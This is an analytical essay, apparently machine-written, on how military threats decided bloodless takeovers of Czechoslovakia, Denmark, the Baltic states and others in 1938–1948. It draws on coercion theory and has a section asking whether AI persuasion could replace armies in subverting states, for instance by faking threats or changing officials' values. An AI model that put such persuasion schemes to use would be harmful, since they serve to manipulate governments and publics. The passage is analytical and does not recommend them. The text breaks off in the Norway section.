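# Military Force Behind Bloodless Political Takeovers, and Whether AI Persuasion Could Replace It

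## Bloodless takeovers and the claim that force decides them

A bloodless takeover is a change in who rules a state that an outside power brings about or backs, with little or no fighting. The best-known cases come from Europe between 1938 and 1948, when Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union gained control of smaller countries, several of them without a battle. On paper, such a takeover can look like ordinary politics, as when a prime minister resigns, a new coalition takes office, or a president invites foreign troops in to keep order. Often an army is nearby, and it is hard to tell how much the army contributed to the result.

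Latvia in 1940 illustrates the problem well. Three days after the Soviet army marched in, the country had a new cabinet, formally approved by its sitting president, Kārlis Ulmanis. *How Soviet "Legitimacy" Was Made* (Zelmenis, 2023)
recounts that Stalin sent Andrey Vyshinsky, a deputy head of the Soviet government, to Riga, where he gave Ulmanis a list of names for the cabinet. Ulmanis asked whether he could change it, and Vyshinsky said no, because Moscow had already agreed to it. (The story comes from a Latvian social democrat close to the communists, who loathed Ulmanis and had no reason to flatter him.) In the July elections, the electoral commission rejected all twelve rival lists of candidates, and at least 24 of the 100 candidates on the one list it allowed sat on electoral commissions themselves. Eighty years later, Vladimir Putin could still write that the Baltic states had joined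 the Soviet Union "with the consent of the elected authorities".

Estonia's president, Konstantin Päts, also stayed in office. In the month after 21 June 1940, the state gazette printed 126 of his orders and 34 new laws in the form of presidential decrees (Ilmjärv, 2005, *International Reverberation to Incorporation of Baltic States by Soviet Union*). One of them abolished the Home Guard. Moscow-approved cabinet members or officials in Moscow wrote the texts that Päts signed. Ilmjärv says that the Soviet Union took the Baltic states "not by military conquest but by peaceful means", but also that it did so with ultimatums and military threats. Both statements are true, and lawyers have had trouble with the case because, on Ilmjärv's reading, the Hague Convention of 1907 recognised occupation only where it came about by military action.

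### Subversion, puppet governments and coercive backing

Subversion means weakening or capturing a state by secretly using its own parties, officials, police and media against it. Oxford University Press's *Subversion* (2025), a short introduction to a history of the practice, uses a looser definition, "domestic interference to undermine or manipulate a rival", which would cover quite open meddling. The narrower definition is closer to the one in security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer's *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (2021), which treats secret exploitation as the distinguishing mark. Subversion is attractive because the victim supplies most of the resources. Capturing a party that already has members, or a police force that already has guns, is far easier than building one.

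A puppet government, such as the Latvian cabinet of June 1940, is one that a foreign power creates and keeps in place. A government can be friendly or even devoted to a foreign power without being a puppet. The test is whether that power could remove it.

Coercive backing is force that supports a takeover, and it takes three forms:

- an occupying army, already inside the country;
- overwhelming force nearby, such as an army at the border or outside the capital that could win quickly if ordered in;
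- a believable threat, meaning that the target's leaders expect an attack if they refuse, whether or not they can see any troops.

In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling developed a theory of why a threat can succeed without being carried out. Military backing also affects the people on the winning side. Russia's Presidential Library, in *Lithuania becomes a part of the Soviet Union*, attributes the growing activity of the Lithuanian left in 1939–40 to the "guaranteed moral support of the Red Army".

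### A strong and a weak version of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that subversion never wins control of a state without coercive backing. A weaker version is that such backing greatly raises the odds of success, though subversion may occasionally succeed alone.

One good counterexample would refute the strong version of the claim. It would have to be a state that passed to an outside power's allies through subversion, with no occupying army, no overwhelming force within reach, and no leaders who gave way because they feared an attack. The condition about fear is hard to test. A map can show where troops stood, but only minutes, diaries and telegrams can show what a cabinet feared. If defenders of the strong version may assume that any small neighbour of a great power was afraid, nothing could refute the claim. It seems fairer to count fear only where there is evidence of it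 from the time.

Counting any armed force as backing would also make the strong version true by definition, because whoever captures a state captures its army too. Backing should mean force that the outside power or its local allies command before the takeover starts. This definition matters for Maschmeyer's leading example of subversion aimed at regime change, the coup that the CIA organised in Iran in 1953. The United States had no army in Iran, and Iranian soldiers whom the plotters had won over carried out much of the coup. People died in the street fighting in Tehran, so it was not a bloodless takeover. But it weakens the strong version if that version is meant to cover every kind of subversion, because the plotters got their force from inside the target state.

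No single counterexample can refute the weak version. Refuting it would take a fair comparison showing that attempts with and without military backing succeeded about equally often. The comparison has to include failed attempts and match similar cases, and the historian Thomas Hammond's list of communist takeovers is a natural place to start. Matching matters because a great power sends its army where it most wants control, and it may also try harder there by every other means. Some of the army's apparent effect would then come from those other efforts.

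Maschmeyer's work gives the weak version some indirect support. He writes of the "abysmal track record" of regime-change attempts in the Cold War, which he attributes to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Agents who hurry learn less about the institution they are trying to manipulate, so they are more likely to fail or cause unintended effects. Going slowly and quietly is safer but often achieves little. In his later book, *Subversion* (2024), Maschmeyer concludes that in most circumstances subversion is too slow, too weak or too volatile to be of strategic value. These findings are not about armies, but it is easy to see how an army would help. Governments usually counter subversion by finding and arresting the agents, and a government under occupation cannot safely arrest the occupier's friends.

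### The pact of 1939 and the map of 1945

Much of the evidence comes from the two waves of Soviet expansion. The first began with the non-aggression pact that Germany and the Soviet Union signed on 23 August 1939. The *Secret Supplementary Protocols of the Molotov-Ribbentrop Non-Aggression Pact, 1939* divided the countries between the two powers into spheres of interest. Finland, Estonia and Latvia went to the Soviet side and Lithuania to the German. A line along the Pisa, Narew, Vistula and San rivers split Poland, and Germany declared that it had no political interest in Bessarabia, then part of Romania. On 28 September, Lithuania moved to the Soviet sphere in exchange for Germany taking more of central Poland. In January 1941, Germany sold its remaining claim to a strip of Lithuania for 7.5 million gold dollars. Through these agreements, Germany, the one neighbour strong enough to oppose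 the Soviet Union in these states, agreed not to do so.

Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 ended that arrangement. The second wave followed the Red Army as it drove the Germans back. When the war in Europe ended in May 1945, Soviet troops were spread across most of the eastern half of the continent and in a few places people tend to forget.

| Country or region | Soviet troops in May 1945 | When they left |
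|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Throughout; annexed in 1940, retaken in 1944–45 | After Soviet rule ended in 1991 |
| Poland, Hungary, eastern Germany | In occupation | Early 1990s |
| Romania | In occupation | 1958 |
| Bulgaria | In occupation | 1947 |
| Czechoslovakia | Most of the country; Americans held the far west | End of 1945 (they returned in 1968) |
| Eastern Austria, with Vienna | In occupation | 1955 |
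| Northern Iran | In occupation since 1941, by arrangement with Britain | 1946 |
| Far north of Norway | In occupation | 1945 |
| Bornholm (Danish island) | In occupation | 1946 |
| Yugoslavia | Had fought in the north-east in 1944, then moved on | – |
| Finland | No occupation; a leased naval base near Helsinki from 1944 | 1956 (the base) |
| Albania, Greece, Italy, France | None | – |

By the spring of 1948 communists ruled Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and were well on the way to ruling eastern Germany. Stalin seems to have expected something like this. The Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas recorded him saying during the war that everyone imposes his own system "as far as his army has power to do so". *Stalin, Soviet Policy, and the Consolidation of a Communist Bloc* (2009), an archive-based account by the historian Mark Kramer, reports that the official Soviet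 transcript has very similar words. Kramer argues that without direct or implicit Soviet military backing, communists could have come to power only in Albania, in Yugoslavia and "perhaps eventually in Czechoslovakia".

Albania and Yugoslavia are poor counterexamples to the claim that force decides takeovers, because the communists there had their own partisan armies and had fought their domestic rivals throughout the war. Czechoslovakia is a better one. The communists won 38 percent of the vote there in 1946, and the Red Army had been gone for more than two years when they took full power in Prague in February 1948.

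Austria, Norway, Denmark and Iran all had Soviet soldiers on their soil and none of them became communist, so an army was not enough to bring communists to power. The absence of a takeover in an unoccupied country also does not prove that an attempt would have failed. Kramer writes that Moscow refrained from trying to set up a communist government in Finland and eventually withdrew its support from the communist insurgents in Greece.

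Stalin's intentions also shifted. Tismaneanu, in *Stalinism Revisited* (2009), which includes Kramer's chapter, finds no master plan for the region and no single path to communist rule. In Hungary, the Red Army was present for the elections of both 1945 and 1947. Moscow permitted a free election in November 1945, and the communists got 17 percent. In 1947, Soviet leaders helped to falsify the vote. The soldiers made the second result possible, but their presence doesn't explain why Moscow handled the two elections differently, so what Moscow wanted matters as well as what it could do.

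### The Comintern and the national parties

The army needed local partners, and the communist parties supplied them. The Bolsheviks founded the Communist International, or Comintern, in Moscow in 1919 to direct communist parties abroad. Its member parties were formally its sections, bound by its decisions. In Latvia, Zelmenis notes, the Comintern paid for the party and directed its work, and some of the party's leaders were Soviet citizens. Stalin dissolved the Comintern in 1943, while Britain and the United States were his allies, but its people remained. Most of the Hungarian, Polish, Czech, East German and Bulgarian communists who later rose to the top had spent years in Soviet exile, and many had little choice but to inform for the Soviet security service. In 1947 a smaller body, the Cominform, took over the task of keeping the parties in line. Its members included the French and Italian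 parties.

In Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia these parties began by joining broad coalitions. They took the top posts in the interior ministry, which gave them control of the police. They could then purge the security forces, censor newspapers, and intimidate or remove ministers from other parties one group at a time. The Hungarian leader Mátyás Rákosi later called this "salami tactics". Each step could pass for a cabinet dispute, but a minister who wanted to resist had to consider the police and, behind them, the Soviet Army.

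In 1948, Moscow tried and failed to replace Yugoslavia's leaders through the country's communist party, without controlling the country itself. The letters in Seventeen Moments' *Yugoslav Exception* (1948) begin with a quarrel over the pay and treatment of Soviet advisers and end with a Cominform resolution urging Yugoslav communists to replace their leaders. Moscow also objected to the suggestion that its ambassador had no business collecting information about the Yugoslav party. The Yugoslav leader, Josip Broz Tito, liquidated the pro-Moscow faction before it could act, and Kramer finds that hostile radio broadcasts from the Soviet bloc united the country behind him.

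The Soviet Union had plans for a full-scale invasion, so this was not quite a clean test of subversion without the threat of force. Tito held out anyway. He had his own army and police, and Yugoslavia had no border with the Soviet Union. Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, said he was "absolutely sure" that Stalin would have invaded had there been a common border, according to Kramer's encyclopedia entry *Soviet Bloc*. The episode therefore fits the weak version reasonably well. It also shows that a great power's general strength is different from the force it is ready to use in a particular place.

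### Substitute or complement

Suppose a firm wants 100 debtors to pay. It can send a well-written letter, a bailiff, or both. If it does nothing, 5 pay. With only the letter 8 pay, with only the bailiff 50 pay, and with both 80 pay. In this invented example, the letter complements the bailiff, because it adds 30 payers when there is a bailiff and only 3 when there isn't. If 70 had paid after the letter alone, it would have been a substitute, and the firm could have stopped using the bailiff. The firm can tell which it is by sending the letter without the bailiff and seeing whether it still works. Looking only at debtors who had both wouldn't show this, however good the letter was.

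Persuasion is likewise a substitute for force if it can win control of a state with no coercive backing, and a complement if it makes a given amount of force achieve more, for instance by convincing a cabinet that resistance is hopeless or the public that nothing unusual is happening. It could be a substitute against some kinds of target and a complement against others.

AI persuasion means using AI systems to change what people believe or do, through conversation, tailored messages or fabricated recordings. It could greatly reduce the labour needed for one part of subversion, since a single operator could address millions of people individually, or a few hundred officials with great patience. Maschmeyer was sceptical of a similar hope about hacking. He concludes in his 2024 book that traditional subversion probably still works better, because although hacking lowers costs, works from a distance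 and can spread automatically, it still faces the old trade-off between speed, intensity and control. That conclusion may not apply to AI persuasion, which acts directly on the people who decide whether to resign, sign or resist, rather than on machines.

AI persuasion might replace the armies in these cases or only complement them. If it only complements them, the states with the most to fear are those already within reach of a stronger army. If it can replace them, being far from such an army would no longer protect a state.

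## How a threat of force wins without fighting

A strong country can take what it wants from a weak one, or it can make the weak one hand it over. Schelling (1966) calls the first "brute force" and the second "coercion" in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Brute force works if the attacker is strong enough, whatever the victim thinks, but coercion works only if the victim decides to comply, which depends on what the victim wants and fears.

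This difference matters in a takeover because brute force achieves only what needs no help from the victim. Soldiers can occupy a ministry and arrest the minister, but they can't make clerks keep working or a president sign decrees by strength alone. Schelling compares the problem to taking a man to jail. A hard enough blow will disable him, but then somebody has to carry him. If he is instead put in a painful hold that eases as long as he keeps moving, he will walk there himself. In the summer of 1940, Soviet officials still wanted President Päts's signature on their decrees, even though the Soviet army was already inside Estonia.

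Schelling also argues that the power to hurt works best when its owner holds it back. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but he thinks violence made the Danes submit. A kidnapper who collects the ransom and returns the victim unhurt has still committed a violent crime. So a lack of casualties doesn't show whether force was decisive or irrelevant.

Schelling used the word "compellence" for using a threat to make someone act, as opposed to deterrence, which stops someone from acting. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), an introduction for military officers and officials, emphasises that both require the target to decide to comply, however grudgingly. A takeover by threat is compellence, since the target has to do something, such as dismiss a cabinet or keep its troops in barracks. Scholars generally expect compellence to be harder than deterrence,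 because a government that gives way loses something it already has, suffers a humiliation and may invite the next demand, while one that gives up a plan because of a deterrent threat can pretend it never had the plan.

### What a threat needs in order to work

For a threat to work, the target must know what the coercer wants, believe that refusal will bring punishment, and believe that compliance will prevent it. Schelling quotes Herodotus on the instructions the Persians gave their envoys to some Greek cities in Ionia. The envoys were to ask each city to abandon its allies, and to promise that its houses and temples would not be burned if it did. If a city refused, and only then, they were to threaten its people with slavery, castration of the boys, deportation of the girls and confiscation of the land.

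Anyone can make a threat, so the target has to tell serious threats from bluffs. Costly signals help with this. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, the expected cost of sending the signal must be greater for a state that doesn't want to fight than for one that does. A public ultimatum can meet this condition if voters or colleagues punish leaders who threaten and then back down. A bluffer then has a good chance of being punished, while a leader who means to fight has little reason to worry about it.

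Slantchev points out in *Military Threats* that troop movements, besides sending a signal, cost money, shift the balance of power and can reveal what an army is capable of. Unlike words, an army moved up to the border makes refusal more dangerous even if the target has learned nothing new about the other side's intentions.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in her book *Cheap Threats* that, with drones, contractors and a volunteer army, the United States sacrifices so little by using force that its threats no longer show resolve. By her count, American compellent threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. The political scientist Todd Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, objects that the comparison rests on only 19 cases, and when he reclassifies three doubtful successes, the Cold War figure falls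 to 27 percent. He thinks adversaries understood American signals only too well. In Libya in 2011, President Obama had publicly ruled out ground troops, so Muammar Gaddafi knew how far the United States would go. If Sechser is right, a takeover by threat depends on whether the target believes the coercer would go as far as occupying the country.

Assurances have had much less attention. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) treats them as a commitment problem, in which the coercer must convince the target that it will keep its word later, when it may have reasons not to. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on the subject, Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which anything a coercer does to make its threat more frightening tends to make its promise of restraint harder to believe.

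Promises made in exchange for yielding should be especially hard to enforce in a takeover. A government that gives up an island still has its army and can fight over the next island, but one that gives up its police and army to a foreign power's supporters has no means of enforcing the bargain. It should therefore discount any promise heavily. If it yields anyway, either fighting must have looked very bad or somebody must have made the promise sound better than it was.

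### When a target yields

The following condition is an illustration, and nobody should expect to measure its terms in a real crisis. It builds on the comparison in Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, where a target weighs what it keeps by giving in against what it expects from a war. The target yields if

q·k > p·V − c + r

where

- V is the value the target puts on its independence;
- p is the chance of keeping that independence by fighting;
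- c is the cost of fighting;
- r is the value of a reputation for resisting, which may discourage later demands;
- k is what the target keeps by yielding, provided the coercer keeps its promise;
- q is the chance that the promise holds.

For simplicity, we assume that a lost war and a broken promise both leave the target with nothing. All six quantities are the decision-makers' own estimates.

Suppose that V is 100, p is 0.3, c is 20, r is 0 and k is 40. Fighting is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. If the leaders think the promise has a 20 percent chance of holding, yielding is worth 8 and they fight. If they put the chance at 50 percent, yielding is worth 20 and they give in, even though the armies are the same.

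Without a threat of attack, a target that refuses is certain to keep its independence (p = 1) and suffers no losses from fighting (c = 0), so refusing is worth 100. Yielding is worth at most 40, even if the promise is completely reliable, so no assurance can make it the better choice.

Persuasion could still enter in three ways:

- *Better assurances.* The persuader raises q, as in the move from 20 to 50 percent. This works only on a target that already has something to fear.
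- *A faked threat.* Suppose the supposed invader is actually weak, so that the target has a 90 percent chance of keeping its independence and a war would cost it only 5. Refusing is worth 85. If a bluffer convinces the leaders that the true figures are 30 percent and 20, they will think it is worth 10 and may give in.
- *A change in what people value.* The leaders come to think less of independence and more of life under the other side. If V falls to 60 and k rises to 90, a promise with an 80 percent chance of holding makes yielding worth 72 against 60 for refusing, with no threat at all.

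Persuasion complements force when it offers better assurances, but it would replace force if it changed people's values. A faked threat falls in between, because it needs no army but still depends on the fear of one, and it works only until the target checks. The arithmetic therefore leaves open whether force is necessary, but it shows that a persuader without any threat, real or imagined, has to change what people want, which seems much harder than convincing frightened people that they will be all right.

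It also matters whose estimates go into the condition. A president may care about his own life and pension as well as his country. A promise of safe retirement could therefore raise k for him while doing nothing for anyone else. Schelling makes a related point about the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs could terrify Londoners, but to Churchill they were a practical problem of late trains and frightened workers, and he was not going to change policy because of a few casualties. Pressure on the public doesn't automatically put pressure on the cabinet. A persuasion campaign could likewise change a million minds without reaching the dozen people who decide whether to resist.

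### What 210 recorded threats show

The best data on compellence come from *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011). Sechser collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a piece of territory, and backed the demand with a threat of force. He counted a threat as successful if the target complied in full.

| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
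|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| With a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger outspent the target militarily | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not outspend the target | 47 | 59.6% |

Other counts are similar or lower. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, whose review of five studies puts the success rate of compellence at about 35 percent. For deterrent threats on behalf of another state, two studies that Sechser cites found success rates of 59 and 50 percent. These rates fit the belief that compellence is harder than deterrence, though the samples are not really comparable. Some targets complied fully only after the challenger had used some force, so full compliance doesn't mean that nobody was hurt.

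Threats succeeded far less often without a show of force, in only six of 48 cases. One explanation is that mobilising troops is a costly signal, but it may also have made the target's defeat more likely, and challengers who mobilised may have been more determined in other ways. Sechser presents these figures as simple associations that need further testing. He also found that threats by democracies did no better than others (40.0 against 42.1 percent), which is awkward for the theory that leaders who must answer to voters make more believable threats. Moving troops seems to help a threat succeed more than publicly committing to it does.

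Only 23 of the 210 episodes involved demands about leaders or regimes, the kind closest to a takeover. One is Germany's demand in 1938 that Austria appoint particular people to key cabinet posts. With so few and such varied cases, a success rate for this group wouldn't mean much, but there is some reason to expect it to be low. Phil Haun, one of several scholars whose explanations Sechser lists, attributes American failures to excessive demands, often for regime change. This fits the condition above, since a ruler who has to give up power keeps very little by yielding.

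### Why strong states' threats often fail

Challengers with bigger military budgets do worse, according to Sechser, partly because they ask for more. In the simplest version of his bargaining model, the coercer makes one demand and the target accepts it or fights. A coercer that knows exactly what the target expects from fighting never provokes a war. If fighting is worth 10 out of 100 to the target, as in the example above, the coercer demands 90 and the target accepts.

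Real coercers have to guess what a target will accept. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coercer has a 70 percent chance of winning the whole 100, and that a war would do 10 worth of damage to the coercer, 20 to a reluctant target and 10 to a tough one. Either target would accept a demand for 80, but only the reluctant one would accept a demand for 90. If the tough one fights, the coercer can expect 70 − 10 = 60. Demanding 90 is therefore better on average than demanding 80 as long as the chance of meeting a tough target is below one in three. If the coercer becomes so strong that war does it no damage, that threshold rises to one in two. The stronger coercer gets more on average, but it accepts a higher risk of war, so more of its threats can fail.

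Targets also consider future demands, because a reluctant target that resists now may be mistaken for a tough one and face a smaller demand later. In Sechser's model, if the target expects a later dispute worth half as much as this one, the most it will concede now falls from 90 to 85.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) starts from this point. A challenger could compensate a target for the damage to its reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate that damage and so offer too little. In the yield-or-resist example, a target that gave the promise a 50 percent chance of being kept yielded, because yielding was worth 20 and resisting was worth 10. If its reputation for resisting is worth another 15, resisting is worth 25 and the target fights. It would still yield if the challenger let it keep 60 instead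 of 40, since yielding would then be worth 30, but a challenger that doesn't know the value of the target's reputation has no reason to offer that. Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland, which refused Stalin's demands in 1939.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, think the reputation argument is more complicated than it needs to be. In their account, the target resists because it expects a powerful challenger to make more demands however it responds now. It has no hope of deterring anyone and would rather fight while it still has something to fight for. In the condition, Sechser's explanation corresponds to a high r and theirs to a low q. A convincing promise to make no further demands would help with both, since a target that believed it would have less need to show the challenger its resolve.

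They tested their account in March 2018 with a survey experiment on 1,028 Americans. Participants played policy advisers in an imagined 2025 crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the Americans refuse, China will harass their forces in the region. The researchers randomly varied who had military superiority there, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more.

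Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the assurance less believable, by about 0.2. A record of restraint towards Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point and had no measurable effect on belief in the threat. The record also made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist. This is fairly direct evidence that more believable assurances reduce resistance, because the demand and the forces were the same and only the expectation about later conduct differed.

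China's power on balance made these participants more willing to give in, whereas in Sechser's data challengers that spent more failed more often. The two results are compatible because China asked for the same islands in the experiment no matter how strong it was, while real challengers can raise their demands as they grow stronger.

The experiment was very different from a takeover. Nobody's government was at stake, and the participants learned about China's record from fictional American experts whom they had little reason to doubt. A real cabinet would ask who was vouching for the promise and why. Every participant also faced a threat, so the experiment can't show what an assurance would achieve without one.

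### The threats that nobody records

Fearon's argument about selection is another reason to be careful with the success rates. States decide whether to enter a crisis partly based on how they expect it to end. Fearon applied this to a dispute about deterrence. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had found that 34 of 58 deterrent threats succeeded. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein excluded the cases in which they doubted that the attacker or the defender was serious, and found at most two successes in the remaining ten.

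Fearon thinks the second result is to be expected. If a defender looks likely to fight, opportunists stay away, and the challengers who come anyway want the prize badly enough to risk a war. A further threat from the defender probably won't stop them. So across the recorded crises, the more believable deterrent threats may fail more often, even though being believable helps in each crisis.

Something similar could affect the figures on compellence. A weak state probably won't threaten a stronger one unless it has a special reason to think the threat will work, and that alone could produce a high success rate for challengers with smaller budgets. A strong state can risk making threats that are less likely to work. Its easiest victories may also go unrecorded, because a small neighbour that expects a demand changes its policy or its cabinet before one is made. The 36.2 percent is therefore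 poor evidence that military strength makes threats less effective.

Sechser deliberately excludes implicit demands. A target that doesn't comply with an unstated demand may have misunderstood it, and he wanted cases in which both sides knew what was at issue. He grants that excluding implicit demands would be a serious problem for studying deterrence, where "don't invade" usually goes without saying. He thinks it matters less for compellence, because it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action.

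Schelling's account of the American capture of Mexico City in 1847 suggests that an unspoken threat can sometimes be enough. He writes that the Americans didn't have to say what they could do to the city, because the Mexican government had seen them shell Veracruz into surrender earlier that year. But unspoken threats must also fail sometimes, when the target doesn't notice or doesn't care, and those failures are missing from the record too. So it is hard to say whether the recorded success rate is too high or too low, or by how much.

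For takeovers, the omission is more serious than Sechser's defence of it implies, because an outside power with local allies doesn't need to hint. The allies can make the specific demands, as the Hungarian communists did with their salami tactics, and the foreign army only has to be present. Sechser's definition excludes such cases because it requires an explicit demand by one state on another.

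## Small states that yielded and small states that fought, 1938–1940

Between 1938 and 1940, Germany and the Soviet Union made demands on several small neighbours, usually with an army already on the move, and most gave in. Austria's chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, resigned on 11 March 1938 under threat of invasion and told his army not to resist. German troops crossed the border the next morning. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let in Soviet garrisons in the autumn of 1939, so part of the invading army was already inside when the Soviet ultimatums arrived in June 1940. The leaders of all four countries thought refusal was hopeless, and no other power offered to help.

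Participants in three other decisions left minutes, notebooks and memoirs detailed enough to follow events almost by the hour. In two of these decisions, Denmark and Norway answered much the same German memorandum on the same morning. Denmark accepted it and Norway refused.

### Hácha in Berlin

Under the Munich agreement of September 1938, Czechoslovakia ceded its border regions and the fortifications there to Germany. By March 1939 the rest of the country was breaking up. President Emil Hácha dismissed four separatist Slovak ministers, and Hitler invited the Slovak prime minister to Berlin and pressured him, according to *Prague in Danger*, a history by Peter Demetz. Slovakia declared independence on 14 March, and Hácha arrived in Berlin that evening.

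Hitler received Hácha at 1.15 a.m. Hácha was a 66-year-old former judge who had been president for less than four months. Walther Hewel, a diplomat on Hitler's staff, took the minutes, which survive as *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha* (1939). Hácha began with compliments, said he had wondered whether independence was good for Czechoslovakia, and asked that the Czechs be allowed to live their own national life. Hitler replied that the German army would invade from all sides at six that morning, with a division for every Czech battalion. That can hardly have been literally true, since Germany had only about fifty peacetime divisions, but the imbalance was real and Hácha could not check the figure.

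Hitler then said that if the Czechs let the troops in, they would have more autonomy than they had ever had under Austria. If they fought, he said, their army would be gone in two days, some Germans would die, and the resulting hatred would make it impossible for him to grant any autonomy. Hácha answered that resistance would be foolish. He asked how he was supposed to restrain a whole nation within four hours, and whether the Germans could disarm the Czech army in some other way. Hitler said that the decision was irrevocable and advised him to contact the authorities in Prague.

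The Germans were going to invade whatever Hácha did. He could decide only whether Czech soldiers would shoot at them and whether to sign his consent to the occupation.

According to WW2DB's *15 Mar 1939*, Hitler left the room at 2.15, and Göring and Ribbentrop kept pressing Hácha, who fainted twice and gave in at 3.55. Hewel's minutes omit the most famous part of the night, Göring's threat to bomb Prague, but there is good evidence for it. The Nuremberg judges accepted it in their judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces. Göring didn't deny it when the British ambassador confronted him two months later, according to the ambassador's *Extract from letter from Sir Nevile Henderson to Lord Halifax* (1939). The claim in Trove's *Hacha's Ordeal*, a newspaper report from that month, that 800 bombers were waiting is more doubtful, because the report also dates the meeting a day too early.

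If Hewel gives the order of events correctly, Hácha had called resistance foolish before Göring threatened to bomb Prague. The threat may therefore have done more to get Hácha's signature than to persuade him not to fight. But Hewel had reasons to make Hácha look willing.

The agreement that Hitler, Hácha and their foreign ministers signed promised the Czechs "the autonomous development of their national life". German troops crossed the border at six, unopposed. The next day Hitler decreed a protectorate, in which a German official could veto the Czech government's measures. The Germans closed the Czech universities in November 1939, so the promise of autonomy lasted about eight months at most. Hácha stayed on as state president until May 1945.

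### Copenhagen, 9 April 1940

Danish governments had long accepted that the German army could easily reach their country. In 1937 the British foreign secretary told Denmark's prime minister, Thorvald Stauning, that Britain would not be able to help, according to *Besættelsesårene 1940-1945*, a Danish history of the occupation. Stauning's government signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in May 1939, though the pact was clearly worthless. By April 1940 the Danish army had 15,450 men, about half of them conscripts with two months' service (Warfare History Network, *German invasion of Denmark*). Germany attacked with two divisions, a motorised brigade, a fleet of bombers and several landings from the sea.

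The Danes had some warning. On 8 April a German column of 2,400 vehicles halted about a mile south of the border. The government could have recalled 36,000 men who had gone home with their uniforms, but it thought a defence useless and did not want to provoke the Germans. It also hoped they were after Norway and would ask Denmark only for bases. That had been the German plan until a few weeks earlier, when the Luftwaffe asked for the airfield at Aalborg and the planners replaced the names of two Danish ports with "Denmark", extending the operation to the whole country.

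Denmark's foreign minister, Peter Munch, noted in his pocket book that he was telephoned at 3.30 a.m. and told that the German envoy was coming at 4.20, as HistorieLab's *Invasionen 9. april* (2025) reports. The envoy arrived as German troops were crossing the border. According to a Danish government memorandum in the Nuremberg transcripts on PHDN (1945), he said that bombers would soon be over Copenhagen, with orders not to bomb until further notice, and that it was up to the Danes to prevent resistance. He also said that Germany would guarantee Denmark's territory and political independence and would not interfere in its internal government. Munch protested and said he had to consult the king.

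Shortly before five in the morning, three German transports entered Copenhagen harbour. About 800 soldiers landed, blew open the door of the old citadel and captured the garrison, according to the *Report to Lord Halifax on the German occupation of Denmark* (1940) by Smith, the British minister in Copenhagen. Some of the soldiers went on to the royal palace, where they were exchanging fire with the guards when King Christian X met his ministers and commanders at 5.45.

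Axel Pontoppidan, a former officer of the guard who knew the king, described the meeting in *Kong Christian under Besættelsen*, written in 1945. The king first asked, "Can we fight?" General Prior, the army's commander, said he was sure fighting had already begun at the border. He urged the king to go with him to a camp outside the city and hold out to the last. The king would not leave his government, and he refused again when Prior said the government could come too. The king asked whether fighting a little longer would change how other countries saw Denmark. Munch replied that a few more minutes would hardly matter. At six the king ordered his forces to stop. The Germans had cut the telephone cable to Jutland, so fighting went on there until about eight, and sixteen Danes died in all.

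The National Museum of Denmark's *German occupation (1940-1945)* attributes Denmark's surrender to German superiority and the fear of bombing. *Besættelsesårene* doubts that the planes had much influence, because nobody in the government disagreed about the main point. That seems right, since the ministers had declined to call up their reserves the day before, when no bombers had appeared. The Germans' attempt at mass persuasion was feeble, as the leaflets they dropped on Copenhagen were in a garbled mixture of Danish and Norwegian.

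Germany's promise to Denmark lasted much longer than its promise to Hácha. Denmark kept its king, parliament, courts and police, and the two countries dealt with each other through their foreign ministries. In *Besættelsestiden 1940-1945* (2014), the historian Niels Wium Olesen explains that this suited Germany, which needed fewer people to run the occupation, received steady deliveries of food and hoped for a propaganda success. Still, the threat of a takeover remained. At 26 meetings between April and early July 1940, the cabinet discussed the danger that the small Danish Nazi party would seize power with German backing, and the Germans learned to use that fear to get their way. They never put the party in power, because a Danish Nazi government would have had no public support and would have endangered the benefits of the existing arrangement.

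Denmark still made more and more concessions. In 1941 it banned its Communist Party at Germany's request, and in 1942 it accepted the Germans' choice of prime minister. Aarhus University's *The occupation, 1940–1945* describes how the arrangement ended. The cooperating parties won over 93 percent of the vote in a parliamentary election in the spring of 1943, but large strikes broke out in August. The Germans demanded a ban on strikes and the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused and ceased to function, and the Germans disarmed the Danish army and navy. The promise had lasted three years and four months, though it weakened over that time.

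### Norway's two refusals

Norway had also neglected its armed forces. Its army numbered some 55,000 to 60,000 men on paper, according to *Norwegian order of battle*, but many of them never reached their units. Germany landed about 9,000 soldiers in the first wave, spread along more than a thousand miles of coast, and many more followed.

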